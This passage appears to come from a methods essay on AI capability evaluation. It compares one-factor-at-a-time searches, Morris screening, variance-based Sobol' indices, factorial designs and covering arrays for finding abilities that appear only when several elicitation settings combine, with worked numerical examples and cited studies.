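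Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) measured something very close to this pattern in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, yes-or-no questions about whether it would make statements typical of a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist. They varied two factors. The first was the number of example answers in the prompt, up to 128, all given in the persona. The second was activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations to push it towards the persona.

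They modelled the log-odds of a persona-matching answer as a sum:

log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1 − α)

Here b is the starting tendency, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. (This m is not the number of necessary factors above.) The sum has no interaction term, and its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Yet behaviour changed suddenly. A small increase in either factor had little effect except near even odds, where the effect was large.

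Bigelow and colleagues could follow the curve at very low probabilities because they read the chances of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model's output probabilities. Evaluators of long tasks cannot do this and have to wait for successes. The fit broke down when the steering was too strong, and steering had no clear effect on some other models, so additivity in log-odds does not always hold. It is still a realistic possibility, and where it holds, a one-at-a-time search can miss the behaviour.

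### Whether factors interact depends on the scale

The five factors above do not interact in log-odds but interact strongly in percentage points, where the same factor adds 0.08 points when it comes first and 46 when it comes last. Both descriptions are correct, because two factors that are additive on one scale may interact on another, as the psychology paper *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* explains.

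In the earlier example, the success rate was 10% at the baseline, 30% with the command line alone and 20% with the stepwise prompt alone. An evaluator who has only these numbers and assumes that the factors do not interact can still make three different forecasts for the two together, depending on the scale used to define interaction. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines interaction on all three scales, for patients who receive one treatment, both or neither.

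| Scale | Meaning of "no interaction" | Forecast for both |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | The gains add | 40% |
| Ratio of success rates | The ratios multiply | 60% |
| Ratio of odds | The odds ratios multiply, so log-odds add | 49% |

The actual figure was 70%, so these two factors reinforce each other on all three scales. But if the danger threshold had been 50%, whether the forecast was reassuring would have depended on the evaluator's choice of scale.

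The gap can be far wider when success is rare. Suppose the evaluator in the five-factor example knew the baseline rate and all five single-change rates exactly. Adding the gains in percentage points would give a forecast success rate of 0.4% for the full combination, while adding them in log-odds would give 73%.

Percentage points are the natural scale for a safety threshold, but additivity on that scale is a strong assumption. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) compares the sets of outcome probabilities for which an effect is the same in two groups, and finds that the set is smallest when the effect is a difference in rates. This result covers all mathematically possible probabilities and doesn't show which ones occur in practice, but it means that an evaluator shouldn't treat simple addition as the neutral default.

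Measuring the effects on a different scale does not help in the ten-factor example. When m is two or more, changing any one factor leaves the success rate unchanged. Each effect is therefore zero on any scale, their sum is zero, and every forecast based on them is for no change.

### When single changes are enough

An evaluator can use the results of single changes to predict behaviour under untested combinations if the effects add on a known scale and there are enough runs to measure them on that scale. Saltelli's group states a stricter condition, a linear model, but additive effects are enough if the search tests every level of each factor. Changing each on/off factor once does this, because such factors have only two levels.

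If effects add in percentage points, a null result can be strong evidence. Suppose an evaluator runs the baseline and each single change 50 times and sees no successes. The best combination's success rate cannot exceed S, the sum of the single-change success rates. The chance of seeing no successes is at most about e^(−50S), which falls to 5% when S reaches 6%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that no combination succeeds more than about 6% of the time. But in the log-odds example, the same result occurs about 80% of the time, even though the best combination succeeds in 73% of runs. The conclusions differ only because of how effects are assumed to combine, and testing single changes cannot check that assumption.

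Some AI systems come close to additivity. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, a September 2026 paper, tested all 16 combinations of four features in a system that looks up documents before answering. An additive model described the results well. Only one of the eleven possible interactions was distinguishable from zero, about as many as chance alone would produce. In that interaction, a feature labelled ToC added 0.29 to the quality score by itself but only about 0.06 once another feature was on. OFAT would have overstated ToC's value in the full system and otherwise lost little, but the researchers could learn this only by running the combinations.

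Modellers in other fields often skip that check. For their 2019 review, Saltelli and colleagues took the twenty most-cited sensitivity analysis papers from 2012 to 2017 in each of 19 subject areas and kept 280 after removing duplicates and unsuitable papers. They report that 42% failed the elementary requirement to explore the space of inputs properly. In their detailed breakdown, they classed 34% of the papers as one-at-a-time, 41% as global and 25% as unclear or lacking a sensitivity analysis. Their estimate of the share with inadequate methods ranges from just over 20% to 65%, depending on how the unclear cases are treated. They could confirm that the model was linear in only 7% of papers, while 61% used clearly nonlinear models.

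The article in UABDivulga had given a much worse figure, 96% of analyses in 2014. That came from searching texts for the names of global methods, which, according to the later review, misses papers that use simpler global techniques without naming them. The hand count is more believable, although it covers only highly cited work. One reason the reviewers give for the habit, familiar to anyone who runs AI agents, is that a program is more likely to crash when a modeller changes more inputs at once. They count this in favour of global methods because the crashes expose bugs. Finding bugs helps a capability evaluator too, but a crashed run gives no evidence of what the model can do.

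### Interactions that OFAT finds at once

OFAT can detect some interactions. Suppose the behaviour appears in 60% of runs when exactly one of two factors is on, and never otherwise. From the all-off baseline, two of the ten single changes reveal it. OFAT finds this behaviour from any baseline, because flipping either factor always changes its rate from 0 to 60% or from 60% to 0.

This is a very strong interaction, because the effect of each factor reverses when the other factor's setting changes. Changing either factor raises the success rate by 60 points in half of the configurations and lowers it by 60 points in the other half, so each factor's main effect is zero. An evaluator who looked only at main effects would wrongly dismiss both factors, but changing one setting at a time would have found the behaviour within eleven configurations.

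A milder and probably more common case is redundancy, where two factors have much the same effect. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) had an agent translate 400 graduate-level theorems into Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematics. They tested all eight combinations of three tools: error messages from the Lean compiler, a search for existing definitions, and draft translations from a specialised model.

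With no tools, 19.75% of the translations were faithful to the original. Compiler feedback alone raised that to 61.25%, and all three tools together gave 60.5%. Search added 13.25 points by itself but less than 1 point once the compiler was available, presumably because the error messages already contained most of what the agent would have looked up.

An OFAT search from the bare model would have found the decisive tool immediately. Adding up the three separate gains would have predicted about 79% for the full set, well above the true figure. For someone claiming that a model lacks a capability, overestimating is the safe error. The dangerous errors come from factors that work only in combination, and a null result from single changes does not rule those out.

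## What Morris screening and variance-based analysis can detect

Morris screening repeats a one-at-a-time search from randomly chosen baselines, which can help an evaluator who worries that a search from one baseline misses something. Variance-based analysis draws whole configurations at random and calculates how much of the variation in the outcome each factor accounts for. Both are forms of global sensitivity analysis, which varies every factor over its whole range. Modellers developed them to learn which inputs matter in simulations with many uncertain inputs, rather than to find a rare result.

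### Morris screening

M. D. Morris set out the method in 1991 in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. With on/off factors, an evaluator would proceed like this:

1. Choose a starting configuration by tossing a coin for each factor.
2. Pick a factor at random, flip it, and record how the outcome changes.
3. From the new configuration, flip another factor, and carry on until every factor has changed once.
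4. Repeat the whole path from a new random start, r times in all.

A path through k factors takes k + 1 runs, so r paths take r(k + 1) runs. Ten paths through ten factors take 110 runs and measure each factor's effect from ten different configurations.

The change at each step, divided by the size of the step, is an elementary effect:

EEⱼ = [f(x with factor j moved by Δ) − f(x)] / Δ

Here f(x) is the outcome in configuration x. For an on/off factor, Δ is +1 or −1, so the effect is always the outcome with the factor on minus the outcome with it off.

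The evaluator then computes two numbers for each factor, the average size of its effects and their spread (standard deviation). In the earlier example, the command line adds 20 points under the plain prompt and 50 under the stepwise one, so its average effect is 35 points and its spread is 15. A spread of zero would mean the command line added the same amount everywhere. A large spread shows that the factor's effect depends on other settings or, for factors with more than two levels, that the response is curved. The spread does not show which other settings are responsible.

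Morris averaged the effects with their signs. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, recommend averaging their absolute values, because positive and negative effects can cancel and make an important factor seem unimportant. The factor described earlier, which raises the success rate by 60 points in half of the configurations and lowers it by 60 in the rest, has a signed average of zero and an absolute average of 60.

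*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) applies Morris screening to a simplified model of a river and a dyke with eight inputs. Five paths, or 45 runs, were enough to identify three inputs with no visible influence on either the height of the flood or its cost. The other five affected the height almost additively, but the effects of most of them on the cost varied from path to path.

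According to *Procedure*, a page of mogp-emulator's software documentation, Morris used only three or four paths in his examples, and later authors mention 10 to 50. Campolongo and her co-authors suggest generating 500 to 1,000 candidate paths and running only the ten or so that lie farthest apart. But Rutjens, Band and colleagues compared nine ways of generating paths in *Elementary effects for models with dimensional inputs of arbitrary type and range* and found that the spread of the paths was a poor predictor of how well each method performed.

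In a variant called the radial design, the search returns to its random starting point after every change. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis. A unified approach* (2011) describes this as OFAT repeated from many baselines, and an ordinary OFAT search as a radial design of size one. Evaluators who already use OFAT can therefore adopt the radial design by repeating the same procedure from more baselines, and can still attribute each effect to a single setting.

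### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based analysis starts from all the configurations an evaluator might run and measures how far their outcomes vary. In the example with the command line and the stepwise prompt, the four success rates are 10%, 30%, 20% and 70%. Their mean is 32.5%, and their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 518.75. This divides exactly into three parts:

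| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Command line by itself | 306.25 | 59% |
| Stepwise prompt by itself | 156.25 | 30% |
| Interaction between them | 56.25 | 11% |

The share due to a factor by itself is its first-order index:

Sⱼ = V[E(Y | Xⱼ)] / V(Y)

Y is the outcome, Xⱼ is the level of factor j, E is an average, and V is a variance. To compute the index for the command line, the evaluator averages the outcome over prompts at each level, which gives 15% without the command line and 50% with it. The variance of those two averages is 17.5², or 306.25.

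The total index adds every interaction in which the factor takes part:

Tⱼ = E[V(Y | X₋ⱼ)] / V(Y)

X₋ⱼ stands for all the factors except j. The evaluator now holds those factors fixed, finds the variance that factor j alone produces, and averages that variance over their settings. The command line produces a variance of 100 under the plain prompt (10% versus 30%) and 625 under the stepwise prompt (20% versus 70%). The average is 362.5, so the total index is 70%, the sum of the 59% and the 11%.

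Researchers call both quantities Sobol' indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2022), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, explain them in terms of knowledge. A factor's first-order index is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if one could fix that factor. Its total index is the fraction that would remain if one knew all the others. The factor has no interactions if the two indices are equal and some if the total is larger, although the indices don't identify which other factors are involved.

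A complete list of interactions would show which factors interact, but the list is long. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2022) point out in *sensobol* that ten factors produce 1,023 terms, 45 of which are pairs. Analysts therefore usually estimate only two indices per factor.

### Estimating the indices from runs

With many factors, nobody can run every configuration, so analysts estimate the indices from a sample. The usual scheme begins with two tables, A and B. Each has N rows, and each row is a random configuration of all k factors. The analyst then builds one hybrid table for each factor. The hybrid for factor j copies A but takes the column for factor j from B.

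Row i of A and row i of this hybrid can differ only in factor j. Any difference between their outcomes is an effect of that factor, measured from a random configuration, as in Morris screening. One standard formula for the total index averages the squares of these differences:

Tⱼ ≈ (1/2N) Σ [f(Aᵢ) − f(hybridᵢ)]² / V(Y)

To estimate the first-order index, the analyst compares the hybrid with B, because the two rows have the same level of factor j and independently drawn levels of every other factor. If their outcomes tend to agree, factor j must have an effect by itself.

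The two original tables take 2N runs and the hybrids take kN, so the total is N(k + 2). With ten factors and N = 1,000, that is 12,000 runs. The formula above, attributed to Jansen, was among the most accurate of the eight that Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) compared in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*. Even a better formula would probably still need many runs. Iooss and Lemaître report that estimating one input's index to within 10% usually takes around 10,000 runs, although more evenly spaced samples can sometimes cut that by a factor of ten.

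The scheme is even less efficient when every factor is on/off. In about half of the hybrid rows, the value taken from B matches the value it replaces from A, so the row repeats a configuration that the analyst has already run. Ten on/off factors also have only 1,024 configurations. With the scheme's 12,000 runs, an evaluator could instead run every configuration about eleven times and would then know the indices exactly, apart from noise. Sampling is more useful when there are more factors or more levels. Twenty on/off factors have over a million configurations, while the scheme with N = 1,000 takes 22,000 runs.

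### The ten-factor example

The previous section described a behaviour that appears in 60% of runs when m particular factors out of ten are all on, and never otherwise. Suppose for now that the evaluator knows each configuration's success rate exactly. The success rate is then 0.6 in a fraction p = 1/2^m of the configurations and 0 in the rest, and its variance is 0.36 × p(1 − p).

To find the first-order index of a needed factor, average the outcome at each of its levels. With the factor off, the average is 0. With it on, the share of configurations that show the behaviour doubles to 2p, so the average is 0.6 × 2p. Two equally likely values that differ by 1.2p have a variance of (0.6p)², or 0.36p². Dividing by the total variance gives

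S = p / (1 − p) = 1 / (2^m − 1)

For the total index, hold the other nine factors still. The needed factor makes a difference only if its m − 1 partners are all on, which happens with probability 2p. The outcome is then 0 or 0.6 with equal chances, and its variance is 0.36/4. The average over all settings of the other factors is 2p × 0.36/4 = 0.36p/2. Dividing as before gives

T = 1 / [2(1 − p)] = 1 / [2(1 − 2^−m)]

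The 0.36 cancels in both cases, so the indices do not depend on how often the behaviour appears once the conditions are right. Factors the behaviour does not need have an index of zero on both measures.

If the behaviour needs m factors on, a Morris path has an (m + 1)/2^m chance of reaching it. The path flips each needed factor once, so these factors pass through m + 1 different on/off patterns. Because the start is random, each of those patterns is equally likely to be any of the 2^m possible ones, only one of which has every needed factor on. The radial design gives the same probability because it tests the starting pattern and the m patterns one flip away.

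| Factors needed (m) | First-order index | Total index | One path meets it | Ten paths (110 runs) miss it | 110 random configurations miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | Almost never |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 75% | 0.0001% | Almost never |
| 3 | 14% | 57% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.00004% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 52% | 19% | 12.5% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50% | 1.1% | 90% | 90% |

For m = 5, a single path finds the behaviour with probability 6/32, so ten paths all miss it with probability (26/32)^10, or 12.5%. The probability that 110 separate random configurations all miss it is (31/32)^110, or 3.0%. An OFAT search from the all-off baseline always misses the behaviour when m is two or more.

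Random configurations are more likely than paths to find the behaviour at least once because their hits do not cluster. Both searches hit the behaviour 3.4 times on average when m = 5. But a path that reaches the right combination usually stays there while it flips factors that make no difference, so its hits come in groups of 1.8 on average and more paths have no hits. Separate random configurations are better for an evaluator who only wants to know whether the behaviour ever appears. Paths are useful for finding out which change made the difference.

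Random configurations are also much better at finding the behaviour in the earlier log-odds example, where each of five factors multiplied the odds of success by about 7.4. In that example, 250 runs that changed one factor at a time had an 80% chance of finding nothing. The average success rate over all 32 configurations is 8.2%, so a search that ran 110 random configurations once each would find nothing only about once in 12,000 searches.

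When m = 5, the five factors each have a first-order index of 3.2%. These sum to only 16% of the variance, and interactions account for the other 84%. An analyst who looked only at first-order indices might drop all five factors, but the total indices in the table, 52% for each factor, would correctly identify them as essential.

But the evaluator needs enough runs to see this. In Morris screening with m = 5, a needed factor has a visible effect only when its four partners are on, which happens in one configuration in 16. The chance that all ten of its elementary effects are zero is (15/16)^10, or 52%. A path that reaches the behaviour reveals at most two of the five needed factors, the last one to be switched on and the next one to be switched off. Once the evaluator has found a successful configuration, they can identify all five by switching off each factor in turn, which takes ten more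 configurations.

The variance-based scheme has a similar weakness when m = 10. Every factor's true total index is 50%, but a given factor's effect appears in only about one row in 1,024. With N = 1,000, which takes 12,000 runs, there is a 38% chance that the effect appears in no row.

If the search never finds the behaviour, every outcome is zero, and neither method has any variation to explain. The variance is zero, so the formulas for the variance-based indices divide zero by zero. The evaluator has only a list of tested configurations, which is evidence to the extent that the configurations were numerous and random.

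### Explaining variance is not looking for a maximum

A partial null result, in which scores vary but never reach the danger threshold, is probably more common. The evaluator can then compute the indices, but a tiny index does not show that a factor cannot matter.

Suppose the behaviour appears only when all ten factors are on, and an eleventh factor, such as the token budget, adds 0.4 to the score whatever the other settings are. The score is 0 or 0.4 almost everywhere, but it reaches 1.0 when all eleven are on. The token budget contributes a variance of (0.4/2)² = 0.04. The behaviour adds 0.6 to the score, so it contributes 0.6² × (1/1,024) × (1,023/1,024), or about 0.00035, less than 1% of the token budget's contribution.

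The token budget's total index is then about 99%, and that of each of the other ten factors is about 0.4%. Analysts commonly use total indices to decide which inputs they can fix at any convenient value. Fixing the ten factors at "off" here would remove almost none of the variance, but it would lower the highest possible score from 1.0 to 0.4. If the danger threshold were 0.5, it would exclude the only two configurations that cross it, which have all ten factors on and score 0.6 without the larger token budget and 1.0 with it.

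The indices would be just as small if the evaluator ran all 2,048 configurations and computed them exactly, because they measure how much a factor matters on average. A rare combination hardly changes that average, however dangerous it is.

Qian and Mahdi (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences*, distinguish three aims of sensitivity analysis. Ranking orders the inputs by influence, screening finds those with little or no influence, and mapping studies how the output behaves across the inputs, including where it reaches its maximum. Qian and Mahdi say that most techniques can rank or screen inputs but cannot do mapping. The *sensobol* paper adds that variance may be a poor summary when outcomes are highly skewed or have several peaks. A capability that is absent from nearly all configurations and strong in a few produces such a distribution.

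This problem gets worse as more settings have to coincide. If the behaviour in this example needed five factors instead of ten, it would contribute 21% of the variance, and each of the five would have a total index of 11%, which would be hard to overlook. I would therefore trust a small total index as evidence against interactions among a few on/off factors, but not against a behaviour that needs many settings at once.

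Evaluators can also improve the odds of finding a combination by sampling configurations with more factors on. The calculations above assume that each factor is on in half of the configurations. If each factor is instead on with probability 0.9, the five-factor combination appears in 59% of configurations (0.9^5) and the ten-factor combination in 35%, so a few random draws would find either one. Like starting with every setting on, this approach requires knowing which levels help, and those levels must not interfere with each other. Random sampling does not have to be uniform, and any sensitivity index depends on the probabilities that the evaluator assigns to the levels.

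### Settings that are not numbers

Morris screening divides the change in output by the size of the step, so it needs a defined distance between a factor's settings. Rutjens and colleagues extend the method to whole numbers and to on/off settings, which they treat as two levels separated by one full step. They also show that analysts must rescale the effects if the inputs have different units. Suppose that raising the token budget by 5 million tokens adds 30 points, that allowing one more attempt adds 10, and that these steps cover the full range of each factor. The effects are 6 points per million tokens and 10 points per attempt, so attempts look more important. Rescaling to the full range gives 30 and 10, which makes the token budget look more important.

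Three different scaffolds have no natural order. Numbering them 1, 2 and 3 places the third twice as far from the first as the second is, but those distances are meaningless. A reasonable remedy is to treat any switch between scaffolds as one full step and use the absolute change in the score. Variance-based indices avoid the problem because they depend only on the average outcomes at each level, not on the distance between levels.

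Both methods also need a single number as the outcome. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) suggests that when a simulation produces a series of values over time, analysts can use its maximum, minimum or average. For an AI agent, the number might be the furthest stage it reached in an attack. This carries more information than pass or fail, and it can vary even when every run fails, so the indices remain defined.

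### Settings that depend on each other

The standard variance decomposition assumes that the factors are independent, meaning any level of one can occur with any level of another. Elicitation settings often violate this assumption. For example, a verdict on each answer is useless to a model that may submit only one, and a scaffold that summarises earlier turns has no effect if the token budget runs out before the context window is full. The random tables would therefore contain impossible or pointless configurations.

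The easiest solution is to merge such settings into one factor whose levels are the workable combinations. For example, the levels could be "one submission", "several submissions without verdicts" and "several submissions with verdicts". Campolongo and her co-authors show that Morris screening can also move groups of factors together, which requires fewer runs but hides the differences between factors in a group.

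Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings, are an alternative to Sobol' indices. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, explain that a factor's Shapley value is a weighted average of the variance it adds to every possible set of the other factors. The values sum to the total variance, even when the factors are dependent, because each interaction is shared equally among the factors involved. In the ten-factor example with m = 5, each needed factor would receive 20%, which lies between its first-order index of 3.2% and its total index of 52%. Like Sobol' indices, Shapley values need many runs and describe the average case.

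### Pass/fail noise

Morris designed his method for deterministic simulations, which always return the same result for the same inputs. An AI agent can pass and then fail in the same configuration, and this noise makes unimportant factors look important.

Random variation between runs can make a factor that does nothing look important. If the model completes a task 30% of the time, two runs of the same configuration disagree with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. An evaluator who runs each configuration once will therefore find an average absolute effect of about 42 points for such a factor, more than the command line's true effect of 35 in the earlier example. The signed average would be close to zero because the accidental gains and losses cancel. Taking absolute values stops real effects of opposite sign from cancelling, but it also stops noise from cancelling. *An Efficient Morris Method-Based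 Framework for Simulation Factor Screening* offers a version of the method that limits the share of false discoveries, but it also concentrates on deterministic simulations.

The total index has the same problem because its formula squares the differences. In the ten-factor example with m = 5, an evaluator might run each row once and record 1 for success and 0 for failure. The noise variance would then be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in the one configuration in 32 that can succeed and zero in the rest, which averages 0.0075. The settings add a variance of 0.0109, so the total variance of a single result would be 0.0184.

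| | True value | One run per row | Average of 50 runs per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total index of a needed factor | 52% | 71% | 52% |
| Total index of an irrelevant factor | 0% | 41% | 1.4% |

With only one run per row, five factors that have no effect would each appear to account for 41% of the variance, and an evaluator might well conclude that all the factors interact with one another. Averaging 50 runs per row nearly removes this error but increases the total from 12,000 runs to 600,000.

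With fewer runs, the evaluator can estimate the noise by repeating only some configurations and then subtract it, or can include a dummy factor that cannot affect the result, such as the name of a log file, and distrust any index that is not clearly larger than the dummy's. Noise distorts first-order indices less. It is independent between runs, so it averages out of the comparison with table B and only makes the index smaller, in this case 1.9% instead of 3.2%.

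Noise also makes a null result more likely. With m = 5, one run per configuration and a 60% success rate, the chance that ten Morris paths never show the behaviour rises from 12.5% to 22%. For 110 random configurations, it rises from 3% to 12%.

A common way to save runs is to fit a statistical model, known as an emulator or surrogate, to a modest number of results, then calculate the indices from the emulator with almost no computation. Francom and Nachtsheim did this for a ten-input model of the strength of metals. An emulator fitted to 1,000 runs gave main and total indices that matched those from two million runs of a well-established direct method. For the emulator types that work best with small samples, they suggest roughly 10 to 100 runs per input, so perhaps 100 to 1,000 runs for ten factors.

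This could make variance-based analysis practical for some AI evaluations, and an emulator that predicts probabilities would also smooth out pass/fail noise. But the metal model's output changes gradually with its inputs, and one input explained about 70% of the variation. An emulator makes good use of the runs it is fitted to, but if they all miss a rare combination, it will predict that nothing happens there.

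### Use on language models

Jiang, Lai and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to language-model performance in *A Mechanism and Optimization Study on the Impact of Information Density*. They studied two models that pick out names of people, places and other entities in English tweets. The factors were six features of the training text, such as its density of names, how repetitive it was and how evenly it covered different kinds of entity. The outcome was the F1 score, which combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct.

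Jiang and colleagues drew 23 subsets of the training data, and trained and tested both models on each. In Morris screening, the density of names had the largest average effect and a large spread. The Sobol' results were consistent with this, since density was the only feature with a significant first-order index in both models. The other features had total indices far above their first-order indices, which the researchers interpret as a sign of interactions.

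The finding about density seems fairly solid, because it also appears in simple correlations of almost 0.8 between density and the F1 score. The interactions are less certain. The standard sampling scheme for six factors takes 800 training runs even with N = 100, so an analysis based on 23 subsets presumably had to estimate most of the results with a fitted model. The features are also unlikely to vary independently, because they are measurements of the same text.

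These factors describe training data, and nobody was trying to elicit a hidden ability. *Beyond Importance* (2026) is even less related to elicitation, since it applies Sobol' analysis to components inside a Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. No published frontier capability evaluation appears to have used Morris screening or Sobol' indices on elicitation settings. The number of runs required may partly explain the absence of full variance-based analysis, which needs 12,000 agent runs for ten factors before any repeats, but it does not explain the absence of Morris screening, which needs 110.

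## Designs that look for combinations directly

Morris screening and variance-based analysis estimate how much each setting matters on average. An evaluator looking for a hidden ability wants to know whether any configuration elicits it, and which works best. Factorial designs and covering arrays suit that aim better because they guarantee that particular combinations of settings are tested. Adaptive optimisers don't guarantee this, but they use each result to choose a more promising next run.

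### Full factorials

A full factorial design runs every combination of factor levels, so three on/off factors make eight configurations. To estimate the effect of a command line, the evaluator compares the average of the four runs that have it with the average of the four that don't. The other two factors take the same four combinations in both groups, so their main effects cancel. Grouping the same eight runs by another factor gives that factor's effect, so every run informs every main effect.

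Strict OFAT can reuse only its baseline runs across comparisons. With three factors, comparing averages of four runs takes four runs at the baseline and four at each of the three changed configurations, or 16 in total. With five factors, the full factorial takes 32 runs, and OFAT takes 96 for the same precision.

This precision doesn't help with a behaviour that appears in only one configuration, because only runs of that configuration can show it. Coverage is more useful for a negative claim. A full factorial tests every combination of the listed levels, so the evaluator doesn't need to assume anything about how the factors combine.

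Researchers have run small full factorials on AI agents. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports results for all 32 combinations of five optional components added to Llama-3.1-8B, each tested on 100 questions from the HotpotQA benchmark. The best score was 0.284 out of 1, from an agent with only one component, labelled T. The agent with all five components scored 0.210, so testing only that agent would have missed the best score. But the number of configurations to test doubles with each added on/off factor.

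### Fractional factorials and the effects they confuse

A fractional factorial runs a chosen part of the full set, and the experimenter accepts that some effects will look identical. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* used one on an agent that writes input files for GEOS, a program that simulates rock and fluids underground. The agent had four optional components:

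- R, a search tool for the program's documentation
- S, a check that stops the agent from finishing with an invalid file
- X, the same check as a tool the agent can call while working
- M, a short cheatsheet

The researchers ran the 8 of 16 combinations that had an even number of components switched on. They scored how closely the agent's file matched a correct one and averaged the scores over 17 tasks and three runs.

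| Components on | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.910 |
| R, S | 0.857 |
| R, X | 0.893 |
| R, M | 0.885 |
| S, X | 0.917 |
| S, M | 0.919 |
| X, M | 0.921 |
| R, S, X, M | 0.885 |

The four configurations with R average 0.037 less than the four without it, by far the largest main effect. Interactions are harder to identify. To test whether R and S interact, one compares the configurations where both are on or both are off with those where only one is on. The first group averages 0.010 less, but those are also the configurations where X and M are both on or both off. The two interactions are therefore confounded, meaning that either could be responsible for the difference.

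Unlike the eight-run plan for seven factors described earlier, this design keeps main effects separate from two-factor interactions, a property statisticians call resolution IV. Main effects can still be confused with three-factor interactions, which experimenters usually assume to be small.

Running an omitted configuration is an easy way to check whether the effects add. The main effects predict 0.923 for S, X and M together. The researchers ran that configuration and got 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.018 between runs, so the prediction was reasonable.

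The fraction also includes all eight combinations of levels for any three of the four components, each exactly once. With ten on/off factors, a resolution IV design takes 32 runs, and each combination of levels for any three factors appears in four of them.

### Covering arrays

In a covering array, every combination of any t factors' levels must appear at least once, but the combinations need not appear equally often. The number t is the array's strength. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) lists the smallest possible sizes. For ten on/off factors, covering every pair of settings takes at least 6 runs, covering every triple takes 12, and covering every combination of four takes 24. OFAT takes 11 runs and covers only three quarters of the pairs.

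In the six-run array, every factor is off in the first run and on in exactly three of the other five. There are ten ways to choose three runs out of five, so each of the ten factors, A to J, can be on in a different set of three.

| Run | Factors switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

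The design includes all four on/off combinations of any two factors. Both factors are off in run 1. Each is on in three of the other five runs, and any two sets of three runs chosen from five must overlap, so both are on together in at least one run. The two sets are also different, so each factor is on in some run where the other is off.

In the ten-factor example, where a behaviour appears only when m particular factors are on, this array always reaches the behaviour if m is two. It reaches 90 of the 120 sets of three factors, but only 30 of the 252 sets of five. Starting with everything on, as suggested earlier, would reach the behaviour in every case, but only if no "on" setting suppresses it. The covering array does not depend on that assumption, because it includes every pair of levels, whichever levels help.

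Random configurations are less efficient for small combinations. Twelve random runs miss a given combination of three settings 20% of the time. An evaluator would need 74 random runs to be 95% sure of including every such combination, according to a bound from Lawrence and colleagues.

Factors with more levels require more runs. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, cover every triple of settings for ten factors with four levels each in 151 runs, where random selection would need about 914. Adding factors increases the number of runs less than adding levels or covering larger combinations. With five levels per factor, going from 20 factors to 30 raises the number of runs needed for four-way coverage by only 24%, from 3,019 to 3,749.

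### How many factors software failures involve

Covering arrays are most useful if important behaviours depend on few factors. The main evidence comes from software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each recorded failure. They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server.

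In the NASA system, one condition was enough to trigger 67% of the failures. Pairs brought the total to 93% and triples to 98%. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to classify, testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. No failure in any of the systems needed more than six conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule and describes testing all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but notes that it can't guarantee finding every defect.

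Testing only pairs can find far fewer faults than these totals suggest. In an experiment described by Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, researchers planted realistic faults in 41 versions of a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Testing every pair of inputs found 53% of the faults, and testing combinations of up to five inputs found all of them.

The failure reports are also biased, because a failure enters a database only after somebody has triggered it, and people are less likely to trigger one that needs eight conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warn that the method may be less effective for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, as the behaviour of most AI agents does.

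A plausible reason why ordinary programs follow the rule is that programmers rarely nest many "if" statements. Slides published by NASA (2012) show a fault that occurs when an altitude setting is zero and a flow volume is below 2.2 litres per minute. The faulty line sits inside two nested "if" statements, one for each condition. This explanation doesn't apply to language models, because their responses don't come from a short chain of explicit conditions.

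A larger problem is that software testers look for failures, while capability evaluators look for successes. Suppose a model completes a cyberattack only when five settings are all right. Any one wrong setting is enough to make it fail, so every entry in a database of its failures could list a single setting as the cause. But an evaluator has to get all five right to see a success. Even if the interaction rule held perfectly for AI agents' failures, it would not limit how many settings a success requires.

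### Combinatorial tests of language models

Recent combinatorial tests of language models also look for failures. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) reordered the four answer options in multiple-choice questions put to GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model. They used a covering array for sequences, in which any three options appear in every possible order. On four subjects, the array's six reorderings found between 78% and 100% of the unstable questions that all 23 reorderings found, with about a quarter of the tests. But they didn't compare the array with six random reorderings, so its structure may have contributed little.

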